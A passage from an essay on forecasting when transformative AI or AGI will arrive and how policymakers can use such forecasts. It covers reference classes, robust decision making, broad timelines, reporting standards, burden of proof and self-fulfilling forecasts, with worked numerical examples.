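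They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a probability given without a justification is such a belief. They have no objection to such forecasts as academic work or as help for private decisions.

### How much of the argument applies to timelines

The complaint about reference classes applies to timelines in a weaker form. Transformative AI has precedents almost by definition, but only two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Davidson's wider reference classes gave first-year chances that varied tenfold. That is a wide range, but estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied more. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and many superforecasters were far lower.

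The complaint about theory mostly applies here too, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticise estimates of AGI's computing needs based on the human brain. Newer timeline models have the advantage that they can fail quickly, as the AI Futures Model did in November 2026.

The point about tiny risks hardly applies, because most of the disputed probabilities for the next few decades are not tiny. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% when the true chance is 30% will probably fall behind an accurate one within sixty or seventy independent questions. The remaining problem is that skill on short-range questions may not transfer to forecasting a date decades away.

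Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting meaningful AI milestones, for which a past record can count as evidence. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it mattered little, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say that if they had believed the same forecast for AGI in a fuller sense, they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. So they think a timeline probability can matter for policy if it is well founded.

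One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented events. They promised to argue for it separately, but any argument would have to pass their own three tests.

They also propose dropping numbers because experts turn vague fears into percentages, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The example can equally support using numbers, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how differently she and the experts understood "optimistic".

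### Probabilities implied by inaction

A minister who refuses to estimate when transformative AI will arrive must still decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs 1 (in billions, say) and would prevent a loss of 50 if transformative AI arrives by 2035. If she compares expected costs, she should prepare whenever

50*p* > 1

or in other words whenever *p* is above 2%. If she declines, she is acting as if the chance were below 2%, whatever she says about the impossibility of forecasting.

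This inference is valid only if she accepts the other numbers. If she thinks the preparations have a one in five chance of working, the threshold rises to 10%. Also, if the 1 is a premium for one year of protection, she should compare it with the chance of arrival in that year. With her original hazard rate of 2% a year through 2031, she could skip the premium until 2032 without losing anything on average, even though she gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

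People also fail to act for reasons unrelated to probability. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, observe that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing, or to take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. A minister who is stuck in this way has not implicitly estimated the probability at 1%. The 2% figure is better understood as a test she can apply to herself. If she wouldn't defend "below 2%" in public, she needs another reason for not preparing.

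### Rules without probabilities

The minister might answer that she doesn't compare expected costs. Lempert and colleagues recommend *robust* strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Their computer programs generate hundreds to millions of these futures and search for ones in which a proposed strategy fails. Planners then change the strategy, usually by making it adapt to new information.

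In the minister's case, preparing costs 1 in every future, while doing nothing costs either 0 or 50. Preparing is the robust choice, and she didn't need a probability to find it. But she did have to decide whether arrival by 2035 was plausible enough to include, which is a crude probability judgement with only two possible answers. If she had left it out, doing nothing would have cost 0 in every remaining future and looked like the better choice.

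The choice also depends on which futures she considers. Suppose she adds one in which transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2035 and the preparations backfire, at a cost of 60 instead of 1. If she wants to minimise either her worst possible loss or her greatest possible regret, she should now do nothing, even if a backfire is extremely unlikely. To avoid letting far-fetched cases decide, she can ask how likely a backfire would have to be to change her mind. If transformative AI by 2035 has a 10% chance, preparing has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of a backfire is less than about 7%. This brings probabilities back, but she only needs to judge whether the chance of a backfire is above or below that threshold.

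Robust planning replaces a probability with judgements about which futures are plausible, how each plan would turn out in them, and what counts as doing well enough. These judgements also form a model, but often one that people who disagree about timelines can share.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Many good policies would pass this test, but it rules out any whose benefits depend on the risk being real, such as the minister's preparations, which would be wasted if transformative AI doesn't come. On those policies, a government that follows the advice acts as if it had set the probability close to zero.

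### Why an even spread is not neutral

A forecaster who is reluctant to favour any date might spread the probability evenly, but there are many ways to do this. Suppose she knows only that the last obstacle to transformative AI will take between 2 and 20 years to overcome. An even spread over years gives a 17% chance that it takes five years or less. She could equally describe the same ignorance as a pace, with researchers completing between 5% and 50% of the work each year. Five years or less means a pace of at least 20% a year, and an even spread over paces gives that a 67% chance.

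In a real example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate modellers can describe the same feature of clouds by how long ice stays in them or by how fast it falls. These quantities are inversely related, so a uniform probability distribution over one is not uniform over the other.

Spreading belief over computing power instead of years has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster assumes that transformative AI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2066. Over that period, she expects the computing power developers can afford to grow from today's level to 10¹⁰ times as much, increasing tenfold every two years until the end of 2036 and tenfold every six years after that.

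| Belief spread evenly over | Chance by end of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 10% | End of 2046 |
| Orders of magnitude of computing power | 20% | End of 2036 |
| Amount of computing power | 1 in 100 million | Early 2065 |

All three rows use the same facts. The first two differ only because growth slows down, since with steady growth each order of magnitude would take the same number of years. Few people would call the third row neutral, because it puts 90% of the probability on the last tenfold increase. But a forecaster who rejects it has to explain why she thinks in orders of magnitude, and her reason will be a belief about how AI improves.

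Someone with imprecise credences can avoid choosing among probability distributions by keeping every possible one in her set, but then her range of probabilities for almost every date runs from 0 to 100%.

### Broad timelines

In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a compromise, arguing that people should hold a distribution covering many decades instead of short or long timelines. His own distribution, for a milestone roughly equivalent to transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It is a precise credence because it gives an exact probability for every date, and its width represents his uncertainty.

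Ord's main reason for a wide distribution is that well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow one has to assume that few of those who disagree with her see things more clearly. He adds that even forecasters known for short timelines have wide distributions. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030 and his 90% point was after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five.

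Ord's reason depends on how much the people who disagree know, and on whether they have seen the same evidence. METR's November 2026 investigation came after his essay, and anyone who finds it convincing has grounds to move a good deal of probability towards the next few years, which they can do while keeping their distribution broad.

The essay is most useful on planning. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date suits her to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since certainty will probably come only when transformative AI arrives. He wants governments to hedge more against an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field, and plans that would still make sense in 2035 with different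 leaders and different leading companies.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI by then, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. If the book would be worth 3 in time and the best quick project 2, the book's expected value is 2.4, and it is still the better choice. For someone who thinks transformative AI is more likely than not within five years, the book's expected value is less than 1.5, and the quick project is better. Ord also notes that work on AI risk may be worth more now, while few people are doing it, which favours quick projects.

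### How wide is too wide

Widening a distribution out of modesty turns it, beyond some point, into a confident forecast. In the earlier example, preparations cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50. If they work for ten years, an even spread over the next 40 years gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving while they last, so preparing is clearly worthwhile. Over 500 years the chance is 2%, and preparing only breaks even. An even spread over 1,000 years implies 99% confidence that transformative AI won't arrive in the next decade, so the minister should do nothing.

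A range of probabilities has a different weakness, because it gives no clear guidance if it includes the threshold for a decision. The professor's range of 10% to 80% is narrow enough for the minister's decision, because all of it is above the 2% threshold. If the professor had the same range for the next five years, it wouldn't help her choose between the book and the quick project, where the threshold is 33%. Forecasters therefore can't tell whether a range is too wide unless they know what decisions readers will use it for.

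No evidence can narrow a probability range of 0 to 100%. Suppose a new report is four times as likely to appear if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, a range of 10% to 80% becomes 31% to 94%, and a range of 1% to 99% becomes roughly 4% to 99.7%. A range of 0 to 100% doesn't change, because the endpoints stay at 0 and 100% and the probabilities in between still fill the whole interval. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Someone who starts by ruling out no probability will therefore learn nothing about the date from METR's reports, however many she reads.

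## Standards for making, reporting and using timeline forecasts

If a consultant tells a minister that there is a "50% chance of AGI by 2040", the minister can't check the number or break it down into the assumptions behind it. Several people have proposed standards that would make such a claim more useful, but each standard has a drawback.

### Making a forecast

A forecast needs a milestone whose arrival people can check. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his yearly *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that Benaich didn't define AGI. Benaich otherwise grades his predictions strictly. He rated his previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he scores a prediction with several conditions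 against all of them, not just the easiest. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

Definitions also affect policy advice. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games run in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A checkable definition is usually narrower than the idea people care about, and so easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes dates on prediction platforms too early as forecasts of AGI in the broad sense.

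They also recommend using more than one model. Most published timelines rest on a few frameworks based on computing power, so agreement among them may come from shared blind spots. Involving economists and historians of technology would help, but it takes time and money. One forecaster's models may also agree only because the same person chose all their inputs, which was a risk with Kokotajlo's three anchors.

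Since forecasts of AGI itself can't yet be scored, Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters should derive some of these predictions from their long-range models and choose ones on which rival models disagree. If everyone expects a benchmark score to rise, correctly predicting the rise doesn't support one model over another. The main objection is that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues say that how to weight long-range forecasts using short-range records is an open problem.

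### Reporting it

Ord's argument for broad timelines is also a reason to report a whole distribution, because a reader who hears only "2040" may plan for 2040. Lohn objects that even a distribution forces uncertainty into a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. He wants policymakers to get at his Belief and Plausibility by asking experts two more questions, how strong the evidence is *for* the event and how strong it is *against*. Whatever remains is ignorance. If the expert is giving an honest probability, then

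probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

A probability of 25% could therefore mean 25% for and 75% against, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn applies this to the dispute between people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and sceptics who put it at 0.1%. Both groups could rate the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.05%, and differ only because the sceptics rate the evidence against it at about 50% and the worried group at 0.15%. Lohn doesn't claim that this explains the dispute, since nobody asked either group to rate the evidence. The extra questions take little effort, but analysts have had less practice with such numbers than with probabilities, and no outcome could show that a figure for the strength of evidence was wrong.

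The best-known reporting standards come from *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wants readers to be able to judge how much an analysis should change their minds. He mainly advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details, to show which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. He admits that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity broke the second rule because it didn't make clear how much his conclusion depended on randomised trials.

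A claim can rest on a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion, or a vague impression from conversations. Muehlhauser thinks all of these are acceptable if the author labels them, and he gives "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" as a good example. In a report on animal consciousness, he published probabilities for various species and a table of four factors that seemed relevant. He told readers that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition, then thought about what might have influenced him, and then filled in the table, rather than calculating the probabilities from the factors. Readers of a timeline model also need to know what its inputs are based on.

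His example of a forecast reported with its level of support is that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". The second figure is the minimum probability that would remain if the more doubtful arguments failed.

Full transparency takes a lot of work and carries risks. Muehlhauser describes a charity review with 125 endnotes and says that this much documentation probably isn't worth the effort for most analysts. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) decided that explaining nearly all of its thinking was not an appropriate goal. Its *Challenges of Transparency* lists some of the practical problems. Anything the organisation publishes can hurt its reputation, and explaining its decisions usually means writing about other organisations. Forecasters who rely on confidential results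 from AI companies have a similar problem.

Two further practices come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes its models' output separately from its forecasters' final views and gives numbered reasons for revisions. Readers can then see whether a bad forecast came from the model's equations or the forecasters' adjustments, and whether a new date reflects news about AI or a change in the forecasters' thinking. Both practices take little effort, but a forecaster who has to publish a revision every quarter may start to treat ordinary noise as news, and the reasons she lists afterwards may not be why she changed her forecast.

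Forecasters should also disclose their interests. Many have used scores on the FrontierMath benchmark as evidence of progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. They also disclose that language models did most of the drafting of their own report. Requiring independence could exclude people inside AI companies, who often know the most, and readers may use a disclosed interest as an excuse to ignore a good argument.

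### Rewriting "50% chance of AGI by 2040"

Suppose the consultant rewrites her claim to meet these standards. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

| Standard | What the forecast now includes |
|---|---|
| Checkable milestone | By 31 December 2040, most members of the LEAP expert panel agree that a system meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is on sale |
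| More than one model | If current methods are enough, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year; if not, 2%; she gives each case a 50% chance |
| Near-term prediction | By the end of 2027 a model will meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work (80% likely in the first case, 30% in the second) |
| Model's output and final view | The model gives 51% by 2040; she lowers this to 46% because she sees a 10% chance, which the model ignores, that war or a treaty will block AGI for the rest of the century |
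| Whole distribution | 10% by the end of 2028, 19% by 2030, 46% by 2040 and 80% by 2100 |
| Strength of evidence | 23% for arrival by 2040, 27% against, 50% ignorance |
| Judgement | The 2% comes from a list of past technologies; everything else is her own estimate |
| Revisions | After METR's report on Anthropic, she raised the chance that current methods are enough from 40% to 50%, which added five points to the model's figure for 2040 |
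| Interests | An AI company pays for a third of her work |

The rewriting has changed her answer. The original 50% was roughly her model's output, and she had never subtracted anything for war or a treaty. The model's chance of arrival within *n* years from the start of 2027 is

1 − ½(0.9ⁿ + 0.98ⁿ)

which is 51% for the 14 years to the end of 2040. To show which assumptions matter most, she changes them one at a time.

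| Changed assumption | Model's chance by 2030 | Model's chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 51% |
| Yearly chance if current methods are enough: 5% or 20% | 13% or 33% | 38% or 60% |
| Yearly chance if they are not: 1% or 4% | 19% or 25% | 45% or 60% |
| Chance that they are enough: 30% or 70% | 16% or 26% | 40% or 61% |

A minister planning for 2030 should therefore mainly question the 10%, which is a guess. For 2040, all three inputs matter, and whether the near-term prediction comes true will provide some evidence about the last one. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast for 2040 rises to 60% if an AI model has met the standard for an employee and falls to 34% if none has.

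### Who bears the burden of proof

Many people think a forecast of transformative AI as early as 2040 is so wild that it needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, had this reaction himself and tried to make it precise. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, listeners are sceptical because almost no startup becomes Google. That fact gives them a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to move from that probability to the founder's claim.

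The burden therefore depends on the starting point, and Karnofsky considers several. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. He argues that we live unusually early in that history, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000, but this is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate. Davidson's priors for AGI set a much lighter burden. In 2021 they put the chance of AGI by 2060 at 13%, while Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about 50%. If the two milestones are treated as the same, moving from 13% to 50% requires evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't.

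A sceptic who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2060 would have needed even stronger evidence, because moving from 13% to 1% takes evidence that favours late arrival by a factor of about 15. Forecasters should explain the distance between their forecast and a stated starting point, whether their timelines are short or long. A very early date will usually need stronger evidence because a short period starts with little probability, but so will near-certainty that AGI won't arrive this century.

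People can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Forecasters who extrapolate trends put it on anyone who expects the trend to break, while economists may put it on anyone who expects growth to leave the range of the past two centuries. Karnofsky found the economic argument reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He mainly replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history. Since then AI has improved quickly, but Todd found no large effect on the economy so far, so the evidence since 2021 supports continued AI progress much better than it supports a break from past growth rates. Karnofsky also warns against overly general rules of scepticism, because some people presumably do live in the most important century, and a rule that rejects every such claim would mislead them.

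The standard for *acting* on a forecast can reasonably be less even-handed. Winsberg and Harvard describe how people demand stronger evidence for a claim when wrongly accepting it would do more harm. Sarma and colleagues think that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being surprised by a dangerous capability is much worse than building a testing centre too early. They also give the opposing argument that premature regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice, and that an appeal to catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending.

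### Scenarios, triggers and independent tests

Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advise governments to use forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to plan for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A minister could likewise ask what her department would do if AGI arrived in 2029, in 2040 or after 2060, and which of those plans it has yet to make. She would still need probabilities to decide how much to spend on each one.

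They also want forecasts to state how a decision would change the outcome. A 20% chance of some event is hard to use if nobody knows whether a new law would make it 10% or 30%.

Different policies can respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do, even before those systems are on sale, and base support for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. The government would still have to set up retraining and unemployment schemes years before it needed them. Research funding should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and restarting it is wasteful.

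They recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise long timelines. But they are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. Good thresholds are also hard to choose in advance. A sensible compromise is a trigger that commits the minister to a meeting by a fixed date but leaves the response open. Even that may be too slow if progress is fast enough, and Sarma and colleagues say yearly reviews would be useless if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

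Sarma and colleagues' other main recommendation is that outsiders test influential models. These testers would rerun a model, vary its inputs, build rival models with different structures and look for futures in which it fails. The errors that titotal found in the AI 2027 model show why this is worth funding. However, few people are qualified to do it, and many of them know the modellers. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of this work would come too late to matter.

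### Robust decision making

The robust planning that Lempert and colleagues recommend is known as robust decision making. In its full form, the planners:

1. list the possible plans, the main uncertainties, and what would count as success
2. calculate how each plan does in many different futures
3. search for futures in which the leading plan does badly, and work out what these have in common
4. change the plan to deal with them, and test it again
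5. compare the remaining plans, and ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice.

Three futures are enough to show the method. The table gives the total cost in billions of each of the minister's plans, including damage the plan fails to prevent.

| Plan | AGI in 2029, after public warning signs | AGI in 2029, hidden inside a company | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 50 | 0 |
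| Large agency now | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Small team that expands after a trigger | 20 | 47 | 2 |
| Small team with access to company data | 21 | 23 | 3 |

The minister first compares the first three plans without considering the hidden case. A plan's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best plan in the same future. The largest regret is 35 for waiting, 10 for the large agency and 5 for the small team, so the small team looks best. Her analysts then search for futures where that plan does badly, and find that if a company develops AGI internally, the trigger never goes off and the regret is 32. She therefore adds a legal right to see companies' own measurements of their systems, which reduces the largest regret to 8.

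In the last step, she brings probabilities back in. If half of early arrivals would be hidden, the revised plan has the lowest expected cost for anyone who puts the chance of AGI in 2029 between about 10% and 50%, so advisers who disagree widely about timelines could all support it. But someone still has to estimate the 47 and the 23, and a search can only find futures that the analysts' model can represent.

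### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also alter the future it describes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry adopted this pattern, known as Moore's law, as a shared planning target, and companies invested to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could similarly speed it up by attracting money and talent, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

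The effect can be written as an equation. Suppose AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody expected it, and every ten points of published probability attract enough investment to add four points. If forecasters publish a probability *f* and everyone believes it, the true chance is

0.3 + 0.4*f*

The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 50%. Publishing 80% would raise the true chance to 62%, so the forecast would still be too high. If forecasts instead provoke regulation, the true chance might be 0.7 − 0.4*f*, where *f* is the published forecast. The accurate forecast is again 50%, but publishing 80% would lower the true chance to 38%, so a forecaster might be wrong because people listened to her.

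Forecasters can deal with this partly by stating what response they assume. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their November forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much. This is clearer than including an unstated guess about politics. But nobody can score the forecast if a slowdown happens, and a reader who wants to know what will happen still needs the probability of a slowdown. A forecaster may also be tempted to publish whichever date would have the best effects, but that would be campaigning, and readers who suspected it would trust her other numbers less.

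### The case against strict standards

The consultant's rewritten forecast looks much more authoritative than "50% by 2040", although most of its inputs are guesses. Winsberg and Harvard give an example of how this can mislead. In April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a simple model of Covid-19 to argue that a 30-day lockdown at the peak would reduce the share of people infected from 90% to 70%. He wrote that this would save more than five million lives in India if the disease killed 2% of those infected. Winsberg and Harvard accept that such models can explain why an epidemic eventually shrinks, but not that they can support precise predictions like these. The death rate he assumed was also probably much too high, and at 0.5% the lockdown would save only a quarter as many lives by the same calculation. Bergstrom had stated this assumption, so transparency alone didn't prevent the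 problem.

His model also left out a lockdown's effects on hunger and schooling, so even a perfect prediction of infections would have been inadequate for a minister who cared about those effects. Strict standards for timelines could create a similar bias towards whatever is easy to measure. Time horizons and computing power have already been charted, but it is hard to quantify how far clients will trust an AI accountant, so a forecaster who has to justify every input may leave that trust out.

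Strict standards could also exclude people with good intuition. An experienced researcher may notice that a new system is different before she can explain why. If only people with written models may contribute, her warning will be left out.

These are good objections to requiring forecasters to have a model, but they apply less to asking them to state what their forecasts are based on. Muehlhauser allows an author to write that a view rests on conversations too numerous to summarise. How much more detail to demand should depend on what the forecast is for. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps, which can distort distances because passengers only need to know where to change trains. A researcher talking to a colleague can say "50% by 2040, but that's a hunch" without explaining further. The minister, who may spend billions based on the forecast, should ask for the page of details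 and have someone other than the consultant check it.
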